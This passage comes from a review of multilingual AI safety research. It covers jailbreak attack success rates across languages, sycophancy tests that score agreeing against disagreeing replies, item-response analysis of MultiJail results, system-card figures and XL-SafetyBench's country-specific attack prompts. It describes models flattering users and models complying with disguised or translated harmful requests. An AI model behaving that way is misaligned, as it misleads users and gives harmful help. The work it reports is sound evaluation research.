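Smaller studies by researchers with no apparent stake in selling data have found similar results. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers six models, some of them built for African languages, and uses 400 English prompts with translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. People labelled the answers. For most models, the refusal rate fell outside English and the attack success rate rose. In Yoruba, the apparently safe answers were largely failures to engage with the prompt, so the attack success rate probably understates the problem. Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, which gives models a better chance of following it, but harmful requests still succeeded, most often those involving cultural stereotypes.

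Safety can also be weaker in languages with plentiful training text. *RedVox* (2026), a study of eight speech models in five languages, reports unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Most of the difference came from open models. The worst was Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, whose rate reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points higher than in English. A shortage of French text on the web cannot explain that gap. The result fits the idea that safety training has its own language gap, separate from the one in pretraining, although speech models can also mishear requests.

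These results agree in direction with the fall in refusals across resource tiers that Aziz and colleagues found.

### Agreeing with the user

Developers also try to stop models from telling users what they want to hear, a failing that researchers call sycophancy. For example, a chatbot should disagree with a 14-year-old who writes that a few drinks are harmless at their age. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages to see whether this part of safety training also weakens outside English.

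The models did not write anything. For each prompt, the researchers prepared two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or declines, and calculated how likely the model was to produce each. A model gives a probability to every token in a reply, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The score for the reply is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

score = (1/N) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)]

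Here N is the number of tokens, and dividing by it keeps a reply from scoring badly just because it is long. The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more likely reply. If the agreeing reply scores −1.2 and the disagreeing one −1.5, the prompt counts toward the sycophancy rate, which is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher. The test used 150 pairs of replies in each language for each of 33 topics, ranging from technology to substance use, which gave 188,100 comparisons per model.

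Shah and colleagues used different tiers from those based on Common Crawl. Their high-resource tier has 19 languages and their low-resource tier has 14, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The remaining five, among them Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are "zero-shot", meaning they hardly appear in the data used to train models to follow instructions.

All six models were more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Only Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 3 showed almost no difference between the high- and low-resource tiers. Sarvam-M's rate was 1.0 point lower in the low-resource languages and Gemma 3's was 0.8 points higher, which Shah and colleagues attribute to training aimed at those languages. Sarvam-M was no more sycophantic in the low-resource languages its developer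 worked on, but it had the largest increase of any model in languages outside that work. This is some of the best support for the view, though it is only a comparison between languages, since nobody trained two versions of Sarvam-M to test the effect of that training.

Models held no firmer on dangerous topics than on harmless ones in languages such as Khmer, although one would expect them to if safety training carried over. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference between the high-resource and zero-shot tiers was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on safety-critical ones such as illegal activities. Several models preferred the agreeing reply to safety-critical prompts more than 70% of the time in the zero-shot languages.

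Poor comprehension could explain part of this. A model that understood no Khmer would pick the agreeing reply about half the time if the two replies were otherwise alike. A model that is sycophantic 30% of the time in Spanish could therefore reach 50% in Khmer without being any more inclined to agree. If comprehension were failing on all topics, one would expect similar increases on harmless and dangerous ones. Incomprehension alone would not raise the rate to 70%, but a difference in wording might, for instance if the agreeing replies used more common words.

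Two bilingual volunteers per language checked the translations, with an average kappa of 0.725, so widespread mistranslation is unlikely. But they checked for meaning and would not have caught differences in how common the words were. The study is good evidence that these models' preferences shift in languages they handle poorly, but weaker evidence that the shift is specific to safety.

### How little safety work is done outside English

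People who hold this view usually explain the gap by how little safety work developers do in other languages, from writing refusal examples to red-teaming. Lemofouet and colleagues list as causes uneven coverage of languages in pretraining, too few examples of preferred answers in native languages, and poor transfer of a model's internal representations of safety. They also list a lack of tests that account for culture, which would leave developers unaware of failures.

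Safety research also favors English. In 2025, Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on the safety of language models and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. Most other languages appeared only in large multilingual comparisons, which rarely cover any one language in depth. Yong and colleagues also checked 20 leading multilingual models and found reports of multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five.

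A company can train in Hindi without publishing anything about it, so the other 15 models may have had some of this work. But outsiders can't tell, and a buyer who sees a long list of supported languages shouldn't assume that the safety training covered them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the situation in similar terms. According to its July 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, "safety training rarely occurs in non-English languages," and where it does occur, it covers only a handful of high-resource languages. The forum is well placed to know this, and the admission doesn't flatter its members. But the brief gives no figures, and it cites academic papers for the safety gap between English and other languages, so it isn't a separate measurement of that gap.

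The brief deals with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so it focuses more on attackers than on ordinary users. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Since no company can test all of them thoroughly, the forum suggests full evaluation for priority languages, basic evaluation for others and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. It wants jailbreak tests to cover a wider range of languages, because an attacker can pick one that hardly any customers use.

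It also raises the question of which part of a chatbot fails when a harmful answer gets through, which most of the studies above can't answer. A chatbot usually combines a model with a guard model, a separate classifier that checks users' messages, or the model's answers before users see them. If a harmful answer gets through in Swahili, the model may have failed to refuse, the guard model may have failed to block the answer, or both. More Swahili safety training for the model would not fix a guard model that doesn't work in Swahili. The forum recommends testing the two separately.

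At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One of the two commitments is to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first clear requirement for model providers to run multilingual evaluations, but notes that it isn't binding.

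India's IT ministry described the aim as making AI systems effective across languages, cultures and real uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. "Effective" is broad enough that a company could publish scores for Tamil mathematics and Marathi summaries and say it had kept its promise, without ever testing whether its model refuses a harmful request in either language.

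### Translated prompts and older models

Many of the figures behind this view come from translated prompts or from models that few people still use, and newer tests often give much smaller gaps. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tests models on the same prompts in English and three other languages and scores them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and across all four languages. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English, though three of them scored slightly higher.

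A quarter of the prompts in the full set are in English, so these figures slightly understate the difference. A drop of 0.03 on the full set means a drop of 0.04 in the three other languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest drop, 0.12 becomes 0.16. This is still far from the results of 2023. However, the test covers only four languages, and the view is mainly about the hundreds that tests like this leave out.

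*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers more languages, and its results for open models are harder to dismiss. These are some of the attack success rates on translated prompts:

| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 13.9% |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 25.8% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14.0% | 25.1% |
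| Amharic | 0.6% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 7.8% |

For Qwen-27B and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the safety gap between English and other languages has nearly disappeared, even in Amharic. Attacks on Olmo-32B, from an American nonprofit, succeeded about eight times as often in Bengali as in Chinese. These figures measure only attack success, so some of the low ones could reflect a model's failure to engage with the request, which may be why Olmo looks safer in Amharic than in Albanian.

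The first two columns are hard to reconcile with Migone's bypass rates, none of which averaged below 21.9%. Differences in models and languages may explain some of the discrepancy. The prompts may also contribute, since an automated grader could easily mark an answer to a merely controversial question as unsafe. The degenerate translations that Migone warns about may be another cause. Any single figure for the size of the gap in 2026 would be hard to defend.

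*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of unsafe answers far below the 2023 figure of 79%, even for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts and to 35 (9.3%) of the 375 prompts translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Each of these five languages had between five and eight unsafe answers, too few to say which was worst. The comparison with 79% isn't quite fair, because 9.3% is an average over languages and the older figure is a combined rate.

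The same test shows how translated prompts can mislead in the opposite direction. Llama would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so it looked safer in Yoruba on the copyright prompts. The main results exclude these prompts, which made up 25 of the original 100. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues also found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, contrary to the usual pattern.

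Some evidence for the view is not open to either part of the objection. The study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin is recent and uses human labels. The replication by Marx and Dunaiski is also recent, and it found that current commercial models still gave harmful answers in longer conversations in low-resource languages.

The low rates for Qwen-27B and gpt-oss, including one of 0.3% in Bengali, do not settle whether this view is right, because developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their safety training. If these developers did most of that training in English, it carried over to Bengali and Amharic, and the view is wrong about these models. If they trained in dozens of languages because English alone had not been enough, the low rates support the view.

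## The view that the gap varies by model and is partly a product of the test

Qwen-27B and gpt-oss were each almost equally safe in every language, while Olmo-32B was far less safe in some than in others. One reading of such results is that particular models have safety gaps between English and other languages, but there is no general gap. On this view, translation, grading and chance also distort measurements of those gaps.

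In the largest test of this idea, Zhang and colleagues gave the 315 MultiJail prompts, in all ten languages, to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and sent every prompt to each configuration ten times. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (a clear refusal), and grades of 4 and 5 counted as safe. They excluded the 0.7% of answers that were irrelevant, incoherent or missing.

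### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An attack success rate counts failures without distinguishing between their causes. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt in Swahili, its refusals may be weak in every language, or the prompt may be one that most models fail in English too. Models in general may do worse in Swahili, or the translation may have changed this particular prompt.

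Exam boards have a similar problem. A pupil who scores 60% on a hard paper may be better at maths than one who scores 70% on an easy paper. Exam designers deal with this using item response theory, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from all the pupils' right and wrong answers. It can also pick out unfair questions. If pupils who have never seen cricket do badly on a question about cricket scores, but as well as everyone else on the rest of the paper, the problem is probably the question rather than their maths.

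Zhang and colleagues treat the models as the pupils, the prompts as the questions and a safe answer as a correct one. Their formula for the chance of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ (theta) is how safe the model is in general, like a pupil's ability.
- δ (delta) is how much safer or less safe this particular model is in this language.
- β (beta) is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
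- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language, like the cricket question.
- α (alpha) is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ (sigma) is a function that turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns 0 into 50%, and large positive numbers into probabilities close to 100%.

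English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero for English prompts.

If a fairly safe model has θ = 2, a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0, and δ is 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.2, it is only slightly lower, at σ(1.8), or 0.86. If the prompt also has τ = 1.5 in that language, the chance falls to σ(0.3), or 0.57. A tester who saw only the overall rate for the language might blame the language for a problem with a handful of prompts.

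Real prompts usually separate models more sharply than this one. Their average α is 2.72, and at that value the same three chances are 99.6%, 99.3% and 69%.

One weakness of the method is that γ and τ can explain the same difference. If every prompt were harder in Swahili by the same amount, the formula would fit equally well with a high γ and a τ of zero, or with a γ of zero and the same τ for every prompt. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and kept their τ close to zero.

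They tested this procedure on simulated data with known answers. It worked well when some prompts were harder in other languages and equally many were easier. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, about 60% of the procedure's 40 choices were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random. If English safety training doesn't carry over to other languages, real data should be lopsided in roughly this way. The estimates from the real data are more mixed, with 59% of the τ values positive and 41% negative, but they depend on the same procedure, so the split between γ and τ is uncertain. The study's best-known result doesn't rely on that split, because the result also appears in the plain attack success rates.

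### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any of the other nine languages. Zhang and colleagues call this the English reversal. It depends heavily on which company made the model:

| Family | Configurations | Attack success rate across all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
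| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so 22 of 61 is weaker evidence than it seems. With one configuration per model, six of 16 are least safe in English. If language made no difference, one or two of the 16 would be least safe in English by chance. Six is well above that, but four of the six are versions of Grok.

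Attacks on Grok succeeded 22.0% of the time in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions that answer without first reasoning at length, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For the reasoning versions, it was 10.0% and 6.8%. In English, the reasoning versions' rate was about 25 points lower, a larger difference than between any two of these languages.

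The GPT models followed the more familiar pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but averaging over companies hides this. When Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations, English had the highest attack success rate of the ten languages. Sixteen of those configurations were Grok's, and Grok's 9.7-point difference between English and Bengali would make English look about 2.5 points worse in the pooled results even if the other 45 configurations showed no difference.

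Some measures of the gap can't show that a model is safer outside English. Migone's bypass rate, for example, counts only prompts that a model answered safely in English, and it can't fall below zero. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 35 of 100 prompts in English and 19 in Bengali, and that it answered four of those 19 safely in English. The model is safer in Bengali, but its bypass rate is 4 out of 65, or 6%, which looks like a small weakness in Bengali.

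### Why the cause of the reversal is unsettled

Grok might look safer in Bengali or Javanese only because it doesn't understand the prompts. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used a small GPT model to flag answers that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of Grok's answers across the three low-resource languages, with the highest share, about 4%, in Javanese. Without these answers and the few requests that xAI's service blocked, Grok's attack success rate was still 6 to 10 points higher in English than in the three languages.

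The check counted any engagement with the request as understanding, so it would have missed an answer that was on topic but too vague to do harm. However, the researchers also read 300 prompts and the answers from models that were least safe in English. Typically, the English answer gave detailed help, while the answer in the low-resource language was a short refusal. This is consistent with the models declining the requests rather than answering them badly.

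Another explanation is that the prompts work best in English because people wrote them in English. That would fit the finding that translated role-play attacks draw less harmful answers. But every model received the same prompts, so a weakness in the translations should have shown up in every company's models, and it didn't. It might show up only in models with weak refusals, since a model that declines nearly everything in English has little room to be safer in other languages. That could explain Grok but not DeepSeek, which was among the safest models and still least safe in English.

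Zhang and colleagues also ran one round of XSafety, which drew most of its material from a Chinese test set, so English authorship is a less likely explanation for its results. Of 53 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. The count matches the earlier one by coincidence, because eight Grok configurations were no longer least safe in English and eight GPT configurations now were. XSafety doesn't include Swahili or Javanese, where the GPT models had often done worst, so another language had to rank last. Whether a model counts as "least safe in English" can therefore depend on which languages the tester included.

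The companies may also have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and caution, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. If xAI trained Grok to be more permissive and did most of that training in English, the permissiveness might have carried over only partly to Bengali. People usually blame this failure of cross-lingual transfer for weak refusals outside English, but here it would make Grok refuse more in Bengali than in English. Testing this explanation would require details of xAI's training or access to the model's activations, and the researchers had neither.

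### How well the language predicts a failure

If language were the main cause of unsafe answers, knowing a prompt's language should greatly help predict which answers will be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of predicting whether answers they had held back from their data were safe. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen safe answer as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

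| What the prediction uses | Score |
|---|---|
| The language's average | 0.529 |
| The model's average | 0.701 |
| The model's average in that language | 0.711 |
| The prompt's average in that language | 0.894 |
| The full formula, without τ | 0.887 |
| The full formula | 0.939 |

Language alone predicted the results barely better than chance, partly because Grok and GPT have opposite patterns, which cancel out. But cancellation can't explain why a model's average in the particular language predicted them only slightly better than its overall average, 0.711 against 0.701. For these models, what the user asks for matters much more than which of the ten languages they ask in. This is probably the strongest result for the view.

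Low-resource languages still differ from the rest. Adding τ, a prompt's extra difficulty in a given language, improved the predictions, and large τ values were most common in the two languages with the least text. The extra difficulty was larger than the language's overall effect for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven non-English languages, including Bengali. Someone who asks about many topics in Javanese is therefore more likely to find one where the model's refusals are unexpectedly weak, even if the model's average in Javanese looks fine.

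In one test, a simpler method did better than the full formula. The researchers held back all the models from one company, and the best predictor of how those models would behave was how other companies' models had done on the same prompt in the same language. This predictor scored 0.863, compared with 0.834 for the formula. Models from different companies evidently have trouble with many of the same prompts, which limits how much the models vary.

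All 16 models are commercial, and most are small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. The study is good evidence that the direction of the gap isn't fixed, but its ranking of companies may already be out of date.

### Answers that change between runs

Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt to each configuration ten times, so they could also measure how consistent the answers were. English had the fewest prompts that drew both safe and unsafe answers, while Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had the most.

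An average attack success rate can hide how consistently a model responds to each prompt. For example, a model might be tested on 100 harmful prompts in two languages. In the first, it always answers the same ten prompts unsafely and never the other 90. In the second, every prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer each time it is sent. The attack success rate is 10% in both languages, but a user who sends any one prompt ten times in the second has a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. In the first, repeating a prompt doesn't change the result. Most real cases fall between these extremes, with low-resource languages nearer the second. A pupil who rephrases a question until the chatbot helps would be more likely to succeed in those languages, even without knowing anything about jailbreaks.

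Inconsistent answers also make small tests unreliable. To choose the number of runs, the researchers simulated models whose safety depended on a single underlying trait. In a standard statistical analysis, that trait explained only 24% of the variation in the answers with one run per prompt, and 73% with ten. Many multilingual studies run each prompt once, as the joint exercise by government institutes did for most of its prompts. A single run is least reliable in low-resource languages, where answers vary more and a safety gap is most likely.

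### Faults in the translations and the grading

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate MultiJail, so its translations should be among the better ones. Zhang and colleagues had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali check all 315 prompts in their language. The speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11% of the total.

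Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it does not seem to explain many of the odd results. That figure comes from automated quality scores, which agree only weakly with the human ratings, especially in Chinese. But the human ratings were even less closely related to τ.

A few bad translations can still make safe answers less likely on the prompts they affect without changing the overall correlation much, because only 4% of the checked prompts were poor or unintelligible. Those had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good translations. In the worked example above, that difference lowers the chance of a safe answer from 84% to 77%.

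Six of the 50 most extreme τ values belonged to severe mistranslations, four in Bengali and two in Chinese, when chance would produce about two. One Bengali translation turned a prompt about stealing a car into a question about warming one up. Another changed illegal drugs into medicine. A model has less reason to refuse such a question, but a judge may still mark the answer as unsafe; 57% of the answers to the Bengali car prompt counted as unsafe. A tester would record this as a failure of the model's safety training in Bengali.

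The car prompt also affects a broader conclusion by Zhang and colleagues, that the largest τ values cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons more than in abstract ones such as discrimination. This single prompt, in seven languages, accounts for seven of the 15 largest values. Among the top 100, the average for theft is 4.0, but without those seven it would be about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination. Mistranslation does not fully explain the prompt's high values, because its Thai translation had a τ of 7.9 and the Thai speaker rated that version as at least adequate.

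Good translations can also lose what made a prompt harmful. The native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme τ values, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For instance, a request for an American's Social Security number may not sound like an invasion of privacy in Bengali. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

Some of the original prompts are also questionable. The native speakers pointed out one from a user who wanted to protect their credit card from criminals. The test scores a refusal to help this user the same as a refusal to help a thief. GPT-5.2 rated all 315 English prompts and classed 45 as harmless or mostly harmless.

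Grading adds further uncertainty. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-5.2's safety verdicts matched one researcher's on 93% and another's on 97%. But when Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the attack success rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. The judges' verdicts also differed more often in Javanese (16.0% of answers) than in English (9.5%). Most differences between languages in newer tests are only a few percentage points, about the size of the change from switching judges.

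None of this shows that the tests create the whole gap. If mistranslation were the main cause, translation quality would explain far more than 1% of the variation. Translation errors matter most when someone draws conclusions from a few prompts, such as the dozen or so that cover a topic a school might care about.

### What developers publish by language

If the gap varies this much by model, a buyer needs results by language for the particular model. The obvious place to look is the system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.

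Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card's appendix, 97.84% of the model's answers to single harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, and the rate was close to zero in every language, so extra refusals in weaker languages don't explain the similar scores.

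By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave only combined results for the same seven languages. Without added instructions, 94.67% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless. On Anthropic's website, where the model receives standing safety instructions, 99.53% were.

A combined result still limits how large the gap between languages can be. Suppose the test used the same number of prompts in each language. On the website, 0.47% of answers were harmful, so even if all of them were in one language, the rate in that language would be 3.3%. Without the instructions, the limit is much higher. The model's overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean 5.33% in every language, or 4.5% in six languages and 10.3% in the seventh. The combined over-refusal rate without instructions was 0%, so it was 0% in every language.

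The looser limit is the relevant one for a company or school that builds its own chatbot on the model, because that chatbot wouldn't automatically have the website's instructions. The model scored nearly two points lower than Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that drop to questions about illegal substances. It doesn't report whether the drop varied by language.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted some slippage in the next version's safeguard scores, although most remained very high. A small overall decline could reflect a small change in every language or a large change in one, and only separate results for each language can show which.

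The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. By web share, four of Anthropic's seven languages are high-resource, three are medium-resource and none is low-resource. These languages have a very large number of speakers, so similar results across them are useful. But those results can't show whether the model is equally safe in Swahili or Javanese, where the GPT models in the study by Zhang and colleagues tended to do worst. Testing those GPT models only in Anthropic's seven languages would have missed this weakness.

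Anthropic names the seven languages used in its tests of single requests, but doesn't name any for its tests of longer conversations, where Fable 5.1 does much worse. On suicide and self-harm, the model gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single risky requests without added instructions, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. With the website's instructions, the figures were 100% and 94%. Marx and Dunaiski found that recent commercial models still fail in longer conversations in low-resource languages. Results for long conversations in Swahili would therefore be more informative about the remaining gap than results for more single requests in French.

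## The view that the worst failures are local and translation misses them

Some researchers would consider safety results based on translated English prompts incomplete, even if the translations were careful and covered every language, because many harms depend on a country's own institutions, slang, laws and taboos.

In South Korea, for example, many tenants pay no monthly rent. They give the landlord a large deposit, called jeonse, and get it back when they leave. Someone who never intends to return the deposit can take a family's savings. An English test set might include rental scams, but probably not this one, and translating the set into Korean wouldn't add it. A chatbot could therefore refuse the translated prompts as reliably as the English ones and still help with jeonse fraud, so the test would wrongly show that it was equally safe in both languages. Aya Red-teaming labelled harms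 like this "local". MultiJail has the opposite problem, because it carries American assumptions into other countries.

This view combines the claim that translated tests miss local failures with the claim that local failures are the worst ones. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

### A test built country by country

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around local harms. Its 5,500 cases cover ten countries: France, Germany, Spain, Türkiye, the UAE, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Each country has 450 attack prompts and 100 everyday requests that contain a cultural mistake, all in a single language, such as Hindi for India and Arabic for the UAE.

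The attack prompts cover 50 kinds of harm per country. Half are the same for every country, such as phone scams and election disinformation. The other half are specific to the country, such as jeonse fraud in South Korea. A language model looked for these local harms by searching the web for local laws, social problems and documented cases, and a second model checked its suggestions. Two native speakers then rated the remaining candidates separately, and the researchers kept the best. For each kind of harm, a model wrote 16 plain harmful requests, another model cut them to four, and the native speakers chose three.

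Finally, a model disguised each request and kept revising it until the target chatbot gave a harmful answer. The targets were GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers kept one successful version of each request per chatbot. With three requests for each of 50 kinds of harm, this produced 450 prompts.

All 20 native speakers had lived in their country for at least 15 years, and ten of them co-wrote the paper. Either of a country's two speakers could veto a candidate item. The two agreed on more than 90% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a request sounded natural, but only moderately on how specific a harm was to their country (a kappa of 0.49). Choi and colleagues state that two native speakers reviewed every final item, but the checks they describe cover only the plain requests, not the disguised versions.

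They report three measures:

- The attack success rate includes answers that give only partial or indirect help, so it is stricter than in many other tests.
- The neutral-safe rate is the share of attack prompts that get an irrelevant or incoherent answer, which is non-engagement.
- The cultural sensitivity rate covers the everyday requests. It is the share of relevant answers that notice the cultural mistake.

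GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 82.9% of a sample of answers to attack prompts and 87.6% of a sample of answers to everyday requests.

### Attack success in ten countries

Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models, most of them released between April 2025 and March 2026. Several of the developers have since released stronger ones. On average, attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time with the US prompts, the lowest rate for any country, and 57.0% with the UAE prompts, the highest. South Korea came second, at 52.8%. These are the results for six of the models:

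| Model | Released | US | South Korea | UAE | Average of ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 3.1% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 30.4% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 94.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 92.0% |
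| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the country. Llama and Mistral failed so often on the US prompts that they had little room to do worse elsewhere. The other models gave unsafe answers to an average of 19.0% of the US prompts and 50.5% of the UAE prompts. Even Claude Opus 4.6, one of the safest models, gave unsafe answers to 21.1% of the UAE prompts, compared with at most 7.1% for any other country. A weak command of Arabic doesn't explain the UAE results. On a general knowledge test, the ten models averaged 84.7% in Arabic and 84.5% in Turkish, but attacks succeeded only 39.1% of the time with the Turkish prompts.

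The test gives little support for the view that models handle local harms worst. Attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time for country-specific harms and 44.2% for harms that every country shares. If the view were right, the difference should be much larger than 1.1 points. Choi and colleagues reply that the prompts for shared harms also contained local details, such as the name of a bank or messaging app, which would narrow the difference. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means that the test has no plainly translated prompts for comparison, so it can't show how many of these failures a translated test would have missed.

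### Cultural mistakes in everyday requests

In Türkiye, many people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. A user there who asks for help planning a large dinner might mention, among other details, that the leftover bread will go in the bin. A helpful answer would point out the problem, although the user didn't ask about it.

The ten models detected such mistakes in 69.5% of the US cases but only 38.5% of the Turkish ones and 37.7% of the Indian ones. They often had the necessary knowledge. When Choi and colleagues put the same mistakes into short, direct questions, the models detected 83.2% of them on average, compared with 49.9% when other details surrounded them. For Grok 4.20, the rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. A test made up of direct questions about local customs would therefore overstate how often models detect such mistakes in ordinary use.

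Some of these mistakes would only embarrass the user, but others could break a law on photography or online speech. Models detected legal violations most often (56.3%) and breaches of symbolic taboos, such as unlucky gifts, least often (31.5%).

### Low attack success in locally built models

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 locally built models, three from each country except the US. A government or school might expect such models to handle local harms better. Attacks on France's CroissantLLM succeeded only 8.0% of the time, a lower rate than for any of the ten leading models except the two Claude models, but most of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

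| Model | Country | Attack success | Non-engagement | Appropriate refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

Param2 appropriately refused about one attack in 30, while Sarvam-105B refused nearly two thirds. Param2 still looks safer if attack success is the only measure.

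Across the 27 models, attack success and non-engagement had a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Part of this is arithmetic, because each answer is classed as unsafe, a failure to engage, or an appropriate refusal, and the three shares must add up to 100%. If every model appropriately refused exactly 30% of attacks, the other two shares would add up to 70%, and the correlation would be −1 whatever the reason for the failures.

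The individual results are better evidence. Four of the seven local models with attack success below 35% failed to engage more often than they refused. Two of those four, CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B, also scored close to chance on the general knowledge test. CroissantLLM's figures are less certain, since Choi and colleagues excluded 100 of its 450 answers, mostly because the prompts were too long for it.

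Local models did not detect local mistakes more often than other models. The best local model, EXAONE-236B, detected 30.0% of the Korean mistakes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 89.0%.

### Kazakh and Russian in Kazakhstan

Stronger evidence that local topics are harder comes from Kazakhstan, where many people speak both Kazakh and Russian. In *Qorǵau*, Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, most of them from 2024, in both languages. They translated 2,724 questions on general risks from a Chinese test set, replacing foreign names and places with local ones. Native speakers then wrote 1,062 questions about Kazakhstan and 597 about Russia, on subjects such as disputed history, ethnic relations and politics. The Russian test used all of these questions, and the Kazakh test used all except those about Russia.

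About a third of the questions were harmless but looked risky, so the shares of unsafe answers below aren't attack success rates. They are calculated from the counts Goloburda and colleagues published.

| Model | Russian, general | Russian, regional | Kazakh, general | Kazakh, regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.7% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
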